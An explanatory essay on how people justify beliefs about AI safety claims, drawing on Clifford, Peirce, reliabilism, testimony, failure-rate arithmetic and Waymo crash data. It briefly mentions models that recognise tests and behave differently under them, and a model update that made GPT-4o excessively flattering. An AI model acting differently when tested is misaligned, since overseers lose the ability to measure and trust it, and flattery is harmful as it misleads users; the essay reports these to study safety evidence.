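# How people and organisations come to justified beliefs about AI behaviour and safety claims

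## What it means to hold a justified belief about an AI system's safety

People rely on AI systems to write software, answer medical questions and act for them online, but hardly any of them can check whether those systems are safe. Their beliefs about safety rest instead on things like how a system has behaved so far or what its developer and outside testers report. Whether such grounds are good enough is partly a technical question, but it also belongs to epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and reasons for belief. Philosophers studied the general question long before there were computers.

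In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), one of the best-known treatments of justified belief, the English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send an emigrant ship to sea. The owner knows that the ship is old, was never very well made and has often needed repairs. Other people have suggested that it may not be seaworthy, and he thinks about paying for an overhaul. But he talks himself out of the worry by reasoning that the ship has survived many voyages and storms and so will survive this voyage too, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders and contractors. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is sound. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

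Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound and completed this voyage and many more. He still considers the owner just as guilty, because the fault lay in how the owner came by his belief, and a lucky outcome doesn't change that.

A belief is justified if it rests on grounds good enough to make it reasonable, whether or not it turns out true. In the second ending, the owner's belief is true but not justified. A belief can also be justified but false, as it would be if an owner paid for a thorough survey, got a clean report and then lost the ship to a flaw that no surveyor could have found. Sincerity doesn't make a belief justified either. Clifford's owner is sincere, and anyone who questioned him would have come away sure of his honesty, but his conviction does not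 make the passengers any safer.

Clifford condemns the shipowner morally, but one can agree that the owner lacked evidence without agreeing that he did wrong in believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) points out that the moral conclusion requires a further premise. Clifford extended that conclusion to every belief. William James disagreed, arguing in 1896 that some momentous questions permit belief without sufficient evidence. The weaker conclusion, that the owner's grounds did not support his belief, is the useful one for the rest of this subject.

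Clifford also considers the objection that the owner was free to believe what he liked and was wrong only to let the ship sail without an inspection. He grants that the owner had a duty to inspect the ship however sure he felt. But he doubts that a man who already believes his ship is sound, or wants to believe it, can inspect it as fairly as a man in real doubt. The same worry applies to a company that tests its own product shortly before it hopes to sell it.

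The shipowner's reasons had some value, since a run of safe voyages and the word of honest builders both give some evidence that a ship is sound. But he had not answered the particular doubts about this ship, and he could have done so by having a shipwright inspect the hull while it was in harbour. People who form beliefs about AI systems are often in a worse position, because what they are claiming is less clear and they have no comparable inspection to rely on.

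### The content of a safety claim

A safety claim, as used here, states that a given AI system will not cause a given harm, or will do so only rarely, under stated conditions. It has to specify the system, the harm, the conditions and the rate, because if any of them is missing it is hard to know what evidence would count against the claim. "The model is safe" is incomplete without these details, whereas "the ship is seaworthy" is fairly complete because everyone knows what a ship is for and what it means for one to fail.

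It can be hard to specify which system a safety claim covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes AI models such as GPT-5 from AI systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A claim about one may not hold for the other. Systems can also change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which its makers freeze after certification, with applications that depend on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice. After an update, evidence about the earlier version may not support a claim about the current one.

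The conditions cover who uses the system, for what, with which tools, and how hard they try to make it misbehave. These conditions matter more for a language model than for a machine with one job, because prompts, connected tools and users' habits all shape what the model does. The same model may be harmless as a writing aid but dangerous with access to a company's servers.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, observes that most AI research would count a success rate of 99.9 per cent as excellent. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day fails a thousand times daily. That may be tolerable if the failures are clumsy translations, but it is catastrophic if they are working instructions for a weapon. Commercial aviation designs for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie uses that figure only as an analogy,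 because AI developers have neither the long accident records nor the well-defined failure modes that would make such a number meaningful. The looser principle Navaie takes from aviation is that the evidence should be stronger where the possible harm is worse and harder to undo.

Safety claims also differ logically from capability claims. One success is enough to show that a system can solve a certain equation. A safety claim means that something will not happen, even in situations nobody has tried, and there is no practical limit to what people can type into a general-purpose system. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can cover every possible input, and asks researchers to state bluntly with each result that it holds under specified conditions and that uncertainty grows quickly beyond them.

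Published claims often fall well short of this. The position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives typical examples. "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" on a named benchmark specifies a system, a harm and a rate, but developers usually withhold the prompts and the instructions for scoring the answers, so the conditions are partly unknown. "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation" is vaguer about the system, the harm, the rate and the conditions. The paper also distinguishes describing a result from judging that a model is safe enough. That judgement depends on how much harm is acceptable, which no measurement can determine. A reader can be justified in believing that a system causes a certain harm once in 100,000 uses and still think that this is too often.

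### Learned systems

A shipwright can inspect a hull because people designed it and its parts do what the design intended. Conventional software can be inspected in a similar way, because programmers wrote its rules and another programmer can, with patience, read them and work out what the program will do. The behaviour of today's general-purpose AI systems comes from training on data, not from rules their makers wrote.

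A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. The weights start out arbitrary, so the outputs are useless. Training then sets the weights without anyone choosing their individual values. A training procedure feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the one the example calls for, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across billions or trillions of examples. Further training rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate as good.

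An AI system's code is a poor guide to its behaviour. The code that people wrote describes how to multiply numbers and pass them on, and it would look much the same for a helpful system and a harmful one. The difference is in the weights, which are numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report* describes how these models work internally as still poorly understood. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction* notes that developers discover what a system can do after training it, whereas aircraft designers specify what an aircraft can do beforehand. Researchers can study parts of a network, but nobody can derive from the weights a full list of what the system will do, so most of the evidence for safety claims has to come from observing its behaviour.

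This section is about beliefs about how an AI system behaves, which are different from beliefs in what the system says. A patient who accepts a chatbot's answer about a dose of medicine has a belief about the medicine, whereas the belief that the chatbot seldom gives dangerous doses is about the chatbot. The two are connected, because the patient has little reason to accept the answer without some reason to think the chatbot reliable. They also overlap in one awkward case, when the system describes its own behaviour.

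### Peirce on the fixation of belief

Clifford's shipowner got rid of a doubt in the wrong way. In November of the same year, 1877, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a general account of how people get rid of doubts, *The Fixation of Belief*. It appeared in the *Popular Science Monthly* as the first of six papers on the logic of science. Peirce uses "fixation of belief" to mean the settling of doubt into a stable belief.

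Peirce holds that an inference is good if it belongs to a habit of mind that generally leads from true premises to true conclusions, regardless of how strongly anyone feels drawn to the conclusion. Each habit relies on a guiding principle. Someone who sees a spinning copper disc come to rest between the poles of a magnet, and infers that every copper disc will do the same, assumes that what is true of one piece of copper is true of another. Peirce remarks that this assumption is much safer for copper than for brass. Reasoning about AI constantly relies on a similar principle, that a system will do in the next setting what it did in the last. That principle is safer if learned systems are consistent across settings, as copper is across pieces, than if they vary as brass does.

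For Peirce, a belief is a habit that determines how a person will act when the occasion arises. A hospital that believes its diagnostic system is reliable will act on the output, perhaps for years, without thinking about the belief. Doubt is an uneasy state, which Peirce compares to the irritation of a nerve, and people struggle to end it. He calls this struggle inquiry. Because inquiry begins with doubt and ends when doubt ends, he concludes that its sole object is to settle opinion. A firm belief satisfies people whether it is true or false, even if they imagine that they want a true one.

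An inquiry therefore needs "a real and living doubt", and writing a question down is not enough to start one. A safety review by people who have already made up their minds would not qualify. A proof, in turn, needs only premises that nobody actually doubts, not premises that are beyond all possible doubt.

If people want only settled beliefs, any method that produces them should do. Peirce examines four methods and asks which can last.

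**Tenacity** means taking whatever answer one likes, repeating it to oneself and turning away from anything that might disturb it. Peirce recalls a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed Peirce's mind about free trade. The shipowner uses the same method, but Peirce is much milder about it than Clifford. Peirce says it brings peace of mind and a decisive character, and he sees no objection to a man who can keep it up for a lifetime, since the man never proposed to be rational. The method fails around people who think differently, because sooner or later it occurs to the believer that their opinions may be as good as his own. An engineer who stops reading incident reports about a system he helped to build can stay calm only while his colleagues do not read them either.

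The problem is then how to fix belief in a whole community, and the obvious method is **authority**. An institution decides which doctrines are correct, repeats them, teaches them to the young, keeps people ignorant of reasons to think otherwise and punishes those who dissent. Peirce rates this method far above tenacity. Societies that used it held together for centuries and built the great stone buildings of Egypt, Siam and Europe, and he expects it always to govern most of mankind. Its weakness is that no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. Some people will notice that people in other countries and other ages have believed other things, and that they hold their own beliefs only because of how they happened to be brought up.

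Authority in Peirce's sense includes the power to silence people, so it is narrower than reliance on experts. It doesn't cover a patient who takes a doctor's word when other doctors are free to contradict it, but it would cover a government that declared an AI system safe and banned the publication of contrary findings.

Under the **a priori method**, people discuss a question freely, consider different sides and gradually settle on what seems "agreeable to reason", by which Peirce means what they are inclined to believe. Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Kepler at one time preferred to fit the spheres to the regular solids. Neither was reporting an observation. Peirce thinks this method is more respectable than the other two but fails more obviously, because it turns inquiry into something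 like the development of taste, which follows fashion. Metaphysicians have swung back and forth between material and spiritual philosophies without agreeing. Accident still shapes what people believe, as it does under the method of authority, but less visibly. Some arguments about AI are of this kind. People can find it obvious that a system trained on human writing must share human values, or that any very intelligent system must seek power, without ever having compared the claim with an observed case.

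In the first three methods, something human fixes the belief. The fourth method, **science**, lets beliefs depend on "some external permanency", something on which our thinking has no effect. Its basic hypothesis is that there are real things whose properties do not depend on anyone's opinion, that these things affect our senses according to regular laws, and that anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about it will reach the same conclusion.

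Peirce accepts that the scientific method cannot prove the hypothesis on which it rests, so he offers four considerations instead. First, practising science does not lead people to doubt it, as practising the other methods does. Second, people who are uncomfortable with two conflicting statements already concede that there is some one thing to which a statement should conform. Third, everybody uses the method on many questions and stops only where they do not know how to apply it. Fourth, it has been extremely successful at settling opinion. Peirce adds that science is the only one of the four methods that a person can apply wrongly, which matters a great deal for safety claims. A scientist can follow rules that further investigation would show to be bad, whereas anything a tenacious person does to protect a belief is right by that person's own method, and the state cannot misapply a method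 whose only test is what the state thinks.

Peirce's argument has a gap. He begins by arguing that people want only settled opinions, but ends by recommending science because a person wishes "his opinions to coincide with the fact". He connects the two with the psychological claim that some people begin to doubt a belief as soon as they see that something other than the facts produced it. He supposes that his reader is one of them, and gives anyone who lacks this reaction little reason to change methods. By the last page he has also moved close to Clifford, and calls it immoral to avoid looking into the support of a belief for fear that it is rotten. The gap matters less for safety claims than it might elsewhere, because an AI system will cause harm or not whatever its users believe, and people who act on a false belief about it will tend to find out.

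AI also poses a difficulty of its own. Peirce's method needs an object that stays the same whatever investigators think or do, as a copper disc does. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testing may change the behaviour it is meant to reveal.

### Reliability, testimony and the weight of evidence

Later philosophers defined more precisely two ideas that run through both essays. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman put in its standard form in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified when the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) lists wishful thinking among the processes that fail this standard, and the term fairly describes what the shipowner did.

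Testimony is a statement that others take as a reason to believe what it says. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* makes clear that it has no special connection with courtrooms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that philosophers disagree on whether a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable or may believe the speaker unless there is some reason not to.

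Neither definition settles how far a particular piece of evidence should move anyone. For that there is a simple piece of probability theory. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it enters the following rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards.

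Suppose a coding assistant deletes files without permission either once in 10,000 tasks, as its developer claims, or once in 100. A tester who thinks the two rates equally likely (odds of 1 to 1) runs 300 independent tasks and sees no deletions. The chance of that result is about 97 per cent if the developer is right and about 5 per cent if the true rate is one in 100. The likelihood ratio is roughly 20, so the tester's odds rise to 20 to 1 in favour of the developer's claim, a probability of about 95 per cent. A sceptic who began at odds of 1 to 100 should move only to 1 to 5 on the same evidence.

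How much a tester learns from a clean run depends heavily on the alternative being considered. If the worry is a failure rate of one in 2,000, a system with that rate still has an 86 per cent chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.1, and the tester learns almost nothing. The tester also learns almost nothing if the worry is that the assistant behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The shipowner had a similar problem. A slowly rotting ship completes most of her early voyages, just as a sound one does, so he could learn little from those voyages about the danger he had reason to fear.

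### Five views of what is enough

People disagree about which grounds justify belief in a safety claim. Some hold that a long record of good behaviour is enough, whether or not anyone can explain it. Others think belief can rest on the word of people who know more, such as developers and independent evaluators. Some are stricter and accept only open tests that the claim would very probably have failed if it were false. Engineers in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power also expect a safety case, a written argument that sets out how the evidence supports the claim. Those closest to Clifford's position hold that the evidence for many claims about today's systems is too weak to justify belief, and that people should withhold it.

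## The view that a good record is enough

People who hold that a good record is enough think that if an AI system has done a job many times and rarely failed, we have reason to expect it to keep doing the job, whether or not anyone understands its weights. Doctors took the same attitude to aspirin. They prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it relieved pain, and they had good reason to, because it had worked for a great many patients and its common side effects were familiar.

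If justified belief required that understanding, hardly anyone could have justified beliefs about a learned system, or about much of ordinary science. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. Large computer simulations are opaque to everyone, because they involve more steps than any human could check. Some philosophers worried that scientists were therefore not justified in believing their simulations' results. Durán and Formanek (2018) answered this worry in *Grounds for trust* with a theory called computational reliabilism.

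### Computational reliabilism

The theory applies Alvin Goldman's reliabilism to computers. It holds that a person is justified in believing a system's result if the system usually produces true results. Durán and Formanek borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but if an unreliable machine made it by luck, we have much less reason to expect another. Past success matters because it is evidence of a lasting tendency in the machine.

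Goldman's reliabilism requires a believer's method to be reliable, but doesn't require the believer to know that it is. Durán and Formanek also require scientists who rely on a simulation to be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable, though they need not check every step. Those reasons need support in turn. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from random positions. If the random-number generator is faulty, the results are untrustworthy even if the rest of the program is sound. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

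Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, apply the theory to AI systems and set out its four sources of reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations its makers gave it. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
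- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which followed individual people while the other used larger blocks of population, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. They differed by 5 to 10 per cent on how many people it would infect.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Programmers keep methods that have worked and drop those that have not.
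- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

A system's own record of use is only part of this list, so even the philosophers most sympathetic to trusting what has worked ask for more than a record. Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* and states that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". Reliability depends on how the system would perform over a suitable range of cases, including some that have not yet come up.

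Durán illustrates the difference with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police from everyone else, and reported an accuracy of about 95 per cent. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had evidently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that its output could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because that depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used only faces. Durán also wonders whether the accuracy would survive a larger and more varied set of photographs. This second doubt is more damaging for anyone who relies on records, because a test score covers only the cases in the test.

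A good record in real use can also be limited to one place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, although Durán cites reports that many of the claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

Schmidt and Blatt accept the basic theory but object that it attributes reliability to the computer alone, even though the computer doesn't form the user's belief. Suppose a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that it is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the robot's limitations will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead one person reliably to the truth and mislead another. This means that a record built up by trained operators may not carry over to untrained ones, and even trained operators can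 become complacent after a system has worked well for a long time. Schmidt and Blatt note that Durán has since agreed that the process is broader than the algorithm, but has not worked out the consequences.

They also complain that the theory does not specify how much reliability is enough. They think the threshold should rise with the moral stakes, so that a robot looking for radioactive material needs a much higher rate of true results than one doing something harmless. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes can affect what a person knows, or only what it is wise to do. That dispute matters little if a safety claim states a failure rate, because whether the rate is acceptable is then a separate question.

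Schmidt and Blatt take two more criticisms from other philosophers, both about what a record leaves out. Ramón Alvarado argues that people need some idea of where errors could come from and what they would be like, which means knowing something about how the system works. Pawlowski and Barman point out that someone may attack the system deliberately. An attacker looks for inputs that ordinary users have never tried, so a long record with ordinary users is poor protection. In response to the first criticism, Schmidt and Blatt say that developers should tell independent certifiers about their main design choices and the problems they foresee. Meeting the second requires continued testing by people who are trying to make the system fail.

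### Copper, brass and learned systems

Whether a good record is enough depends on when it is reasonable to infer from past cases to new ones. Peirce thought it safe to infer from one copper disc to every other, but less safe to do so with brass. He gave no reason, but it is probably because copper is an element, whereas brass is an alloy whose proportions of copper and zinc vary from piece to piece. One trial with copper is enough only because people already know that copper is much the same everywhere.

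Learned systems are in one respect more uniform than samples of copper. Two copies of a model with the same weights are identical, so what is true of one is true of the other when they run in the same way. But a model's behaviour also depends on its inputs, which vary enormously.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this is a special problem for software. Engineers can make a bridge stronger than it needs to be and expect it to cope easily with ordinary traffic, because loads vary continuously and a bridge that carries a heavy lorry will also carry a lighter one. Software often lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of circumstances that may look no more demanding than the ones it handled well. Learned systems have the same problem, and *Machine Learning and Knowledge (2023)* argues that this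 is one reason they should be robust as well as accurate. A robust system still gives correct results when its circumstances change somewhat.

A learned system's record is a good guide to its future behaviour if the version stays the same, the new uses are like a random sample of the old ones, and somebody notices when it fails. Littlewood and Strigini add that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. A system that reads one type of X-ray in one hospital may come close to meeting these conditions. A general-purpose assistant is further from doing so, because its users keep finding new things to do with it. Its record may still be a good guide to how well it translates routine letters, but not to how well it gives legal advice.

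### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose that a system does meet these conditions, and that it has completed n uses without a failure. If each use has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run that long is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

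(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A coding assistant's 300 clean tasks therefore rule out failure rates above about one in 100. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million clean uses, and one in a billion takes three billion. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester who sees one failure needs nearly five million uses in all to support a claim of one in a million.

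A service that handles a million requests a day collects three million in three days, more than any team of testers could run by hand in that time. If its failures are easy to notice and its users' requests stay much the same, its record can soon give its operators very good evidence about any failure that happens more than once in a million uses. For a rate of one in a billion, they would need more than eight years without a failure or a change of version.

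Littlewood and Strigini asked a slightly different question, which is how long a system that has worked so far is likely to go on working. They assumed that failures occur at some constant average rate, and that the observer knows nothing about this rate beforehand and treats every value as equally likely. If the system has run for T hours without failing, then:

chance of a further t hours without failure = T / (T + t)

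An observer who knows only that a system has run for some time without failure should expect only an even chance that it will run as long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, the chance of 100 more is about 91 per cent, and the chance of 10,000 more is about 9 per cent. The observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

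The result is consistent with the 3/n rule. On the same assumptions, after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can be 95 per cent sure that the system fails fewer than three times per 1,000 hours on average. But a system that fails once per 1,000 hours on average is well within that limit and has only a 37 per cent chance of running another 1,000 hours without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the assumption of complete ignorance rather unrealistic. So they also considered an observer with prior beliefs who watches a system run for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, this observer would have had to believe before the test that the chance was already 46 per cent. Nearly all the confidence therefore comes from whatever justified the prior belief, such as knowledge of how the system works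 or experience with very similar systems, rather than from the test.

Long use can establish very high reliability. The Bell telephone switches in the United States, which ran complex software, reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But such evidence comes only after people have depended on a system for years, and someone has to decide to use it before then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. They suggested that society could openly accept a less demanding standard early in some systems' lives, as a political decision about risk, instead of overstating what the evidence can prove.

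They also found that cheaper computing had made it feasible to run far more simulated tests. A simulated record can grow quickly, but it is only as good as the simulator and the program that checks each result for failure.

### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxi service is probably the best example of justified trust in a record. Its cars use learned components and do much the same job every day, and their serious failures can be counted because they usually damage a car or injure someone. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

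| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The percentages imply about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

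Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers takes some care, because Waymo must report even minor crashes to the federal road safety agency, while human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. The company's analysts therefore raise the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. They make no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the humans. They also weight the human figures towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. They count every crash, regardless of who was at fault. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, when the record stood at 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the data.

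Waymo has an interest in the answer, so an outside study is useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The figures varied by city, with a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human one.

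Both studies support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in these places. The size of the advantage is less certain because it depends on which crashes count and which human drivers serve as the comparison. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo leaves motorways out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them, and none of the cities has much snow.

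The mileage is also too low to judge fatal crashes separately. US drivers are involved in between one and two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, even a fleet with no fatal crash in 271 million miles could have a true rate as high as 1.1 per 100 million, which is not clearly better than the human rate.

Few other AI systems have a record that outsiders can check like this. IIHS could not calculate crash rates even for other driverless-car companies, because they do not publish their mileage and are not required to. For a chatbot, researchers would need to know how many people asked it for medical advice, for example, and how many of them were harmed. The developer may know the first number, but it often does not see the harm, and there is no equivalent of a police report.

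### A new version

A system's record comes from a particular version, and an update can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended. This happened in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Ferrario's *Through the Sands of Time* treats a system's trustworthiness as something that changes as the system moves back and forth between design and use. Developers may measure it during design, but after release it is generally unknown, and users have only their own impressions.

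Littlewood and Strigini observe that an attempt to fix one fault may introduce a worse one, and that there is no limit to how much worse. They see no way to be confident that this has not happened except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. In some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

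Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions. It defends this by pointing out that researchers studying older safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, pool products from several manufacturers, and that recent miles make up a growing share of its total. Pooling is a fair way to estimate what the technology has done for road safety so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the version on the road today, because a good long-run average can hide a recent decline.

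This matters more for rare harms than for common ones. Suppose that a new version has driven 10 million miles, which does not take long for a fleet that covers millions of miles a week. At the benchmark rates above, human drivers would have had about 38 injury crashes over that distance, and a version as good as its predecessors would have had about seven, so a serious decline would soon be visible. But human drivers would have had only about two crashes with serious injuries, and a version no better than human drivers would have a 12 per cent chance of having none. The new version's own record can therefore soon give users evidence about common harms, but most of their confidence about rare ones has to come from the record of earlier versions.

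Whether one version's good record justifies trust in another depends on how similar the versions are. Engineers often build trust by making small changes and using each new design long enough to see whether it works well. Littlewood and Strigini think this works when the parts of a system interact in simple and well-understood ways, but they know of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. The problem is harder for learned systems, because a short period of further training can change many weights at once.

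One could instead look at the developer's record over all its products. If a company has released n systems, all of them safe, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that the next will be safe at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92 per cent after ten systems. They consider even that optimistic, since a new product usually differs from the old ones in some important way.

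Ferrario proposes replacing plain belief with a degree of confidence, which is justified if the method of assessment usually produces confidence that matches the system's actual trustworthiness. On this approach, an update need not make the earlier record irrelevant, but it should lower people's confidence until the new version has been used enough times without problems. Larger changes should lower confidence more. Waymo tests each candidate version of its software against a set of criteria before release, rather than relying on its record, and later uses the crash figures to check whether those tests were any good.

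### Rare catastrophes

A system with an excellent average can still, on rare occasions, do something terrible. Humphreys objects to reliabilism about algorithms on these grounds, arguing that some errors are so egregious that they should count against a system's reliability even if they are too rare to affect the statistics. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, responds by adding conditions designed to prevent such errors. This may answer the objection for computational reliabilism, which never relied on frequency alone, but it doesn't help someone who has only a record, because the answer depends on the added conditions.

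In data from some large software systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also calculate that a system that just met the aviation industry's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would have about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in the lifetime of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, or roughly 100 million flying hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting the target from the record alone would take 30 such fleets, each flying for 30 years without a catastrophe.

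One reply is to count lesser failures that have the same causes. Airbag deployments are much more common than deaths, and a car that seldom crashes hard enough to set off an airbag will probably kill few people. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Lesser failures are fairly convincing evidence about cars, because the same mistakes do more damage at higher speeds. They are less convincing for a language model whose worst failure would be helping someone make a weapon, because its small errors in everyday conversation may have nothing to do with whether it would give that help.

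A better reply is to reduce how much people have to rely on the system. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines in the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. If the plant needed more protection than that, it had to come from separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 realistic trials without a failure are enough to support a claim of one in 10,000, and running that many is feasible for many systems. A company could treat a coding assistant the same way by keeping backups that the assistant cannot reach. A modest record might then be enough to justify using it, provided that whatever makes the assistant fail does not also damage the backups.

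## The view that belief can rest on the word of others

Very few people have seen an AI system's record first-hand. Even Waymo's crash figures are known to nearly everyone only through Waymo or the insurers' institute that examined them, so a reader who believes the figures is trusting other people to have counted honestly. Most of what anyone believes about history, medicine or distant countries depends on the same kind of trust. People who hold that belief can rest on testimony don't consider such beliefs inferior. They think someone who cannot examine a system can still be justified in believing it safe if a competent and honest person who has examined it says so, though it is hard to work out who is competent and honest.

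### Hume and Reid

The modern debate starts from two Scottish philosophers of the eighteenth century. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), treated testimony like any other evidence from experience. He argued that we believe witnesses because we have often found that what they say agrees with the facts, so our confidence in a statement should depend on how often statements of that kind have proved true. He thought it should fall when witnesses contradict each other, are few in number, are of doubtful character, have an interest in what they say, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently. By this standard, someone who has never compared a company's statements with the facts has little reason to believe its next one.

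Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people trust by nature and learn caution from experience. If trust had to be learned, small children would be the most suspicious, because they have had the least experience. In fact, they believe almost anything, and become more careful as they discover that people sometimes lie. Reid concluded that human nature includes a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what one hears. On this view, a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a reason to doubt them.

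Nobody has checked enough testimony to meet Hume's standard. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that Hume appeals to the experience of mankind, most of which each of us knows about only from other people. Reid's default suits everyday conversation, where speakers seldom gain much by lying and hearers often find out if they do. But a developer stands to gain by calling its model safe, and if the danger is rare, years may pass before anyone finds out that the claim was false.

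Reid and Hume would probably give similar advice on claims like that, because Reid also thought that experience should teach people when to withhold belief. But Reid would start by believing a speaker with no known stake or track record, such as a new university group publishing its first safety review, and Hume would not.

### Trust inside science

John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that even scientists often cannot check things for themselves. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors on the lifetime of charmed particles. No single author had the time or the skills to do all the work, so each of them accepted results that they could not have produced. Hardwig thought that either only the group knows the result, or an individual can know it even though trust in colleagues is part of the justification. In a later paper he called the trustworthiness of a community's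 members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

Checks reduce the amount of trust people need without ever removing it. Scientists document their methods so that others can check them, and journals send papers to reviewers. But an editor still has to trust the reviewers, and a reader has to trust that the authors documented what they really did.

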